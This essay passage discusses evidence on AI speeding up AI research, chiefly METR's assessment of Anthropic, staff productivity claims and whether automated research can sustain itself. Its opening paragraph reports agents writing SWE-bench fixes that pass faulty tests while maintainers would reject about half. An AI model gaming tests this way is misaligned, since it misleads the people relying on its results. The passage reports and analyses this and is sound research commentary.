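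Agents that search for training methods using a poor scoring rule could produce models that pass more tests but are little better at the job. METR's *Notes* include a study of fixes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems with faulty tests. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

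The best outside evidence on the loop's early steps comes from METR, which published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw internal staff surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and data on computing, algorithms, headcount and AI use. They also held about 15 interviews but didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

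METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025, mainly using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For models that Anthropic never released, the date when most employees got access can stand in for a release date. These models matter because, as thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old rate.

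| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, but 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. It covers only errors in each model's score, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and most of the other analyses fit the data about equally well. The figure of 1.4 also has two possible explanations. AECI may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

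METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that it couldn't publish, and the team wasn't unanimous. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, because those are what the benchmarks contain. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration for this reason, and because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

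METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. On that simple split, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.8. If the overall pace actually rose only to 1.3, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24, which is a much weaker feedback loop.

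Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the speed-up. Their analysis also doesn't settle how much AI contributed. The economists and METR could both be right if money and staff started the acceleration and AI has since come to account for more of it.

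So far AI has sped up research mostly by helping people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, which counts against two of the obstacles above, scarce chips and diminishing returns. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic removed the details from the public version.

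### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

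There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis, so "about twice" is best treated as the opinion of well-informed experts.

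The assessment did correct a public statement by Anthropic, which had said in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, and METR calculated from the figures there that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

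### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Benjamin Todd extended the company's data and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

The index is Anthropic's assessment of itself, and its own models made the ratings. It also counts the work that Claude leads regardless of how much that work contributes to the next model. Two months after Claude's share had reached a quarter, METR found no highly significant autonomous contributions to the core of training, so much of what Claude leads is probably routine. If the remaining work depends more on judgement, Todd's trend could slow well before it reaches 100%.

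Other figures from Anthropic are much larger. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of their productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the increase still implies coding agents make each researcher more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

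Eight times the code can easily come to much less research. Economists often assume that output rises with each input raised to the power of that input's share in the work. If code's share is a third, eight times as much code produces

8^(1/3) = 2 times

as much research. With a share of a fifth, the gain is only 1.5 times. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him, and the evidence that AI writes longer code than people do counts against his assumption about quality.

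Anthropic's staff claim even larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they said in informal polls on the company's messaging system in October that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. By the bottleneck formula, even a 12-fold gain would only double the overall pace of progress if it applied to about 55% of the process.

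It also isn't clear what respondents mean by such numbers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test for an earlier claim of this kind. By this test, AI gives a fourfold gain if Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance in exchange for its technical staff working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. According to the essay, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models had passed this test in spring 2026. A programmer who finishes one task in a twelfth of the time could truthfully report a 12-fold gain, even if their gain by this test was far smaller.

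### METR's pilot experiment

An experiment can measure productivity without asking people how productive they feel. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular use.

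Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The two models came out about four months apart. Everyone did the same task, so participants couldn't hold back the work they least wanted to do without AI, a problem that had spoiled METR's second trial with programmers.

The result is weak evidence about research as a whole, though. Success on this task can be measured by time, and nobody had to decide what was worth studying. METR also compared one AI model with another, so the figure isn't the gain over working without AI. METR labels the work an unpolished note that has had less review than its main research.

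A 1.8-fold speed-up may improve the result only slightly. Suppose that people using Opus 4.6 cut a script's running time to 60 minutes by the end of the day. People using Fable 5 might reach 60 minutes after 4.4 hours but get no lower than 58 minutes by the end of the day. They would have worked 1.8 times as fast, but their script would be only 3% quicker. When improvements come easily at first and then become hard to find, as often happens when people optimise code, the time saved overstates how much a better model adds.

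### Whether the loop can sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss for METR, distinguishes feedback in general from what it calls self-sustaining acceleration. Most technologies help improve themselves to some extent, as better machine tools help make better machine tools. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI alone can keep speeding up progress while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay constant.

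A fully automated laboratory might not meet this condition, though people often assume it would. In the formula above, each doubling takes longer than the last whenever d exceeds u, even if no person works in the laboratory.

METR's assessment makes a strong loop more plausible than it was, but doesn't show that such a loop can sustain itself. Training compute was still growing, though no faster than before, and Anthropic was still hiring. Testing for a self-sustaining loop would mean checking whether progress keeps accelerating at a company that has stopped adding chips and staff, and no leading company is likely to stop on purpose.

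The effect looks weaker in OpenAI's figures. The work its agents do each day rose from half a working day per researcher to 5.7 working days, an 11-fold increase. Yet on its internal version of Epoch's index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year on Epoch's own index since late 2024. Much of the growth in agent use is recent and may not have affected finished models yet, and the two indices aren't quite the same. But if heavy use of agents were enough to double a company's pace, OpenAI should probably have seen a larger speedup by now.

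### A country of geniuses or broad automation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would make discoveries in biology and other fields very quickly. Erdil and Barnett rejected this picture in their 2025 podcast. Barnett thought most of AI's value would come from vast numbers of systems doing ordinary jobs, such as organising work, making things and maintaining them. Biologists earn a tiny share of all wages, so automating their work would directly replace only a tiny share of the economy's labour.

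One reply is that wages understate what researchers are worth, because most of the gain from a discovery goes to people other than its maker. Erdil didn't find this very plausible. Barnett added that even if it were true, an AI company couldn't capture those gains either, so it would have little reason to devote most of its computing to biology. Discoveries also need other inputs. If AI finds a promising drug in a week and the clinical trials take six years, patients get it barely sooner than if the search had taken a month.

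These objections are strong against the idea of a country of geniuses that cures diseases, but weaker against the feedback argument. AI research pays the companies that do it, because they sell the resulting models, and they already spend heavily on agents for it. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's public prices, or roughly $600,000 over 250 working days. The size of the research workforce also doesn't limit the value of what it produces. A few thousand people and their agents could in principle develop the systems that do everyone else's ordinary work, in which case the geniuses would lead to Barnett's broad automation.

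Erdil's point about other inputs still applies to that route. At Besiroglu's rate of one unlock every three years, three missing abilities would take nine years. If AI doubles the speed of all the work, that falls to four and a half years. But if half of the nine years goes on things that agents can't speed up, such as building data centres and recording how people do their jobs, doubling the speed of the rest only reduces the total to six years and nine months.

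A little evidence suggests that faster progress at Anthropic has reached ordinary work. Claude Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index about ten weeks after the predecessor's release, although the index's mix of projects may suit the newer model unusually well. Nobody outside the company knows how much AI-assisted research contributed to the increase.
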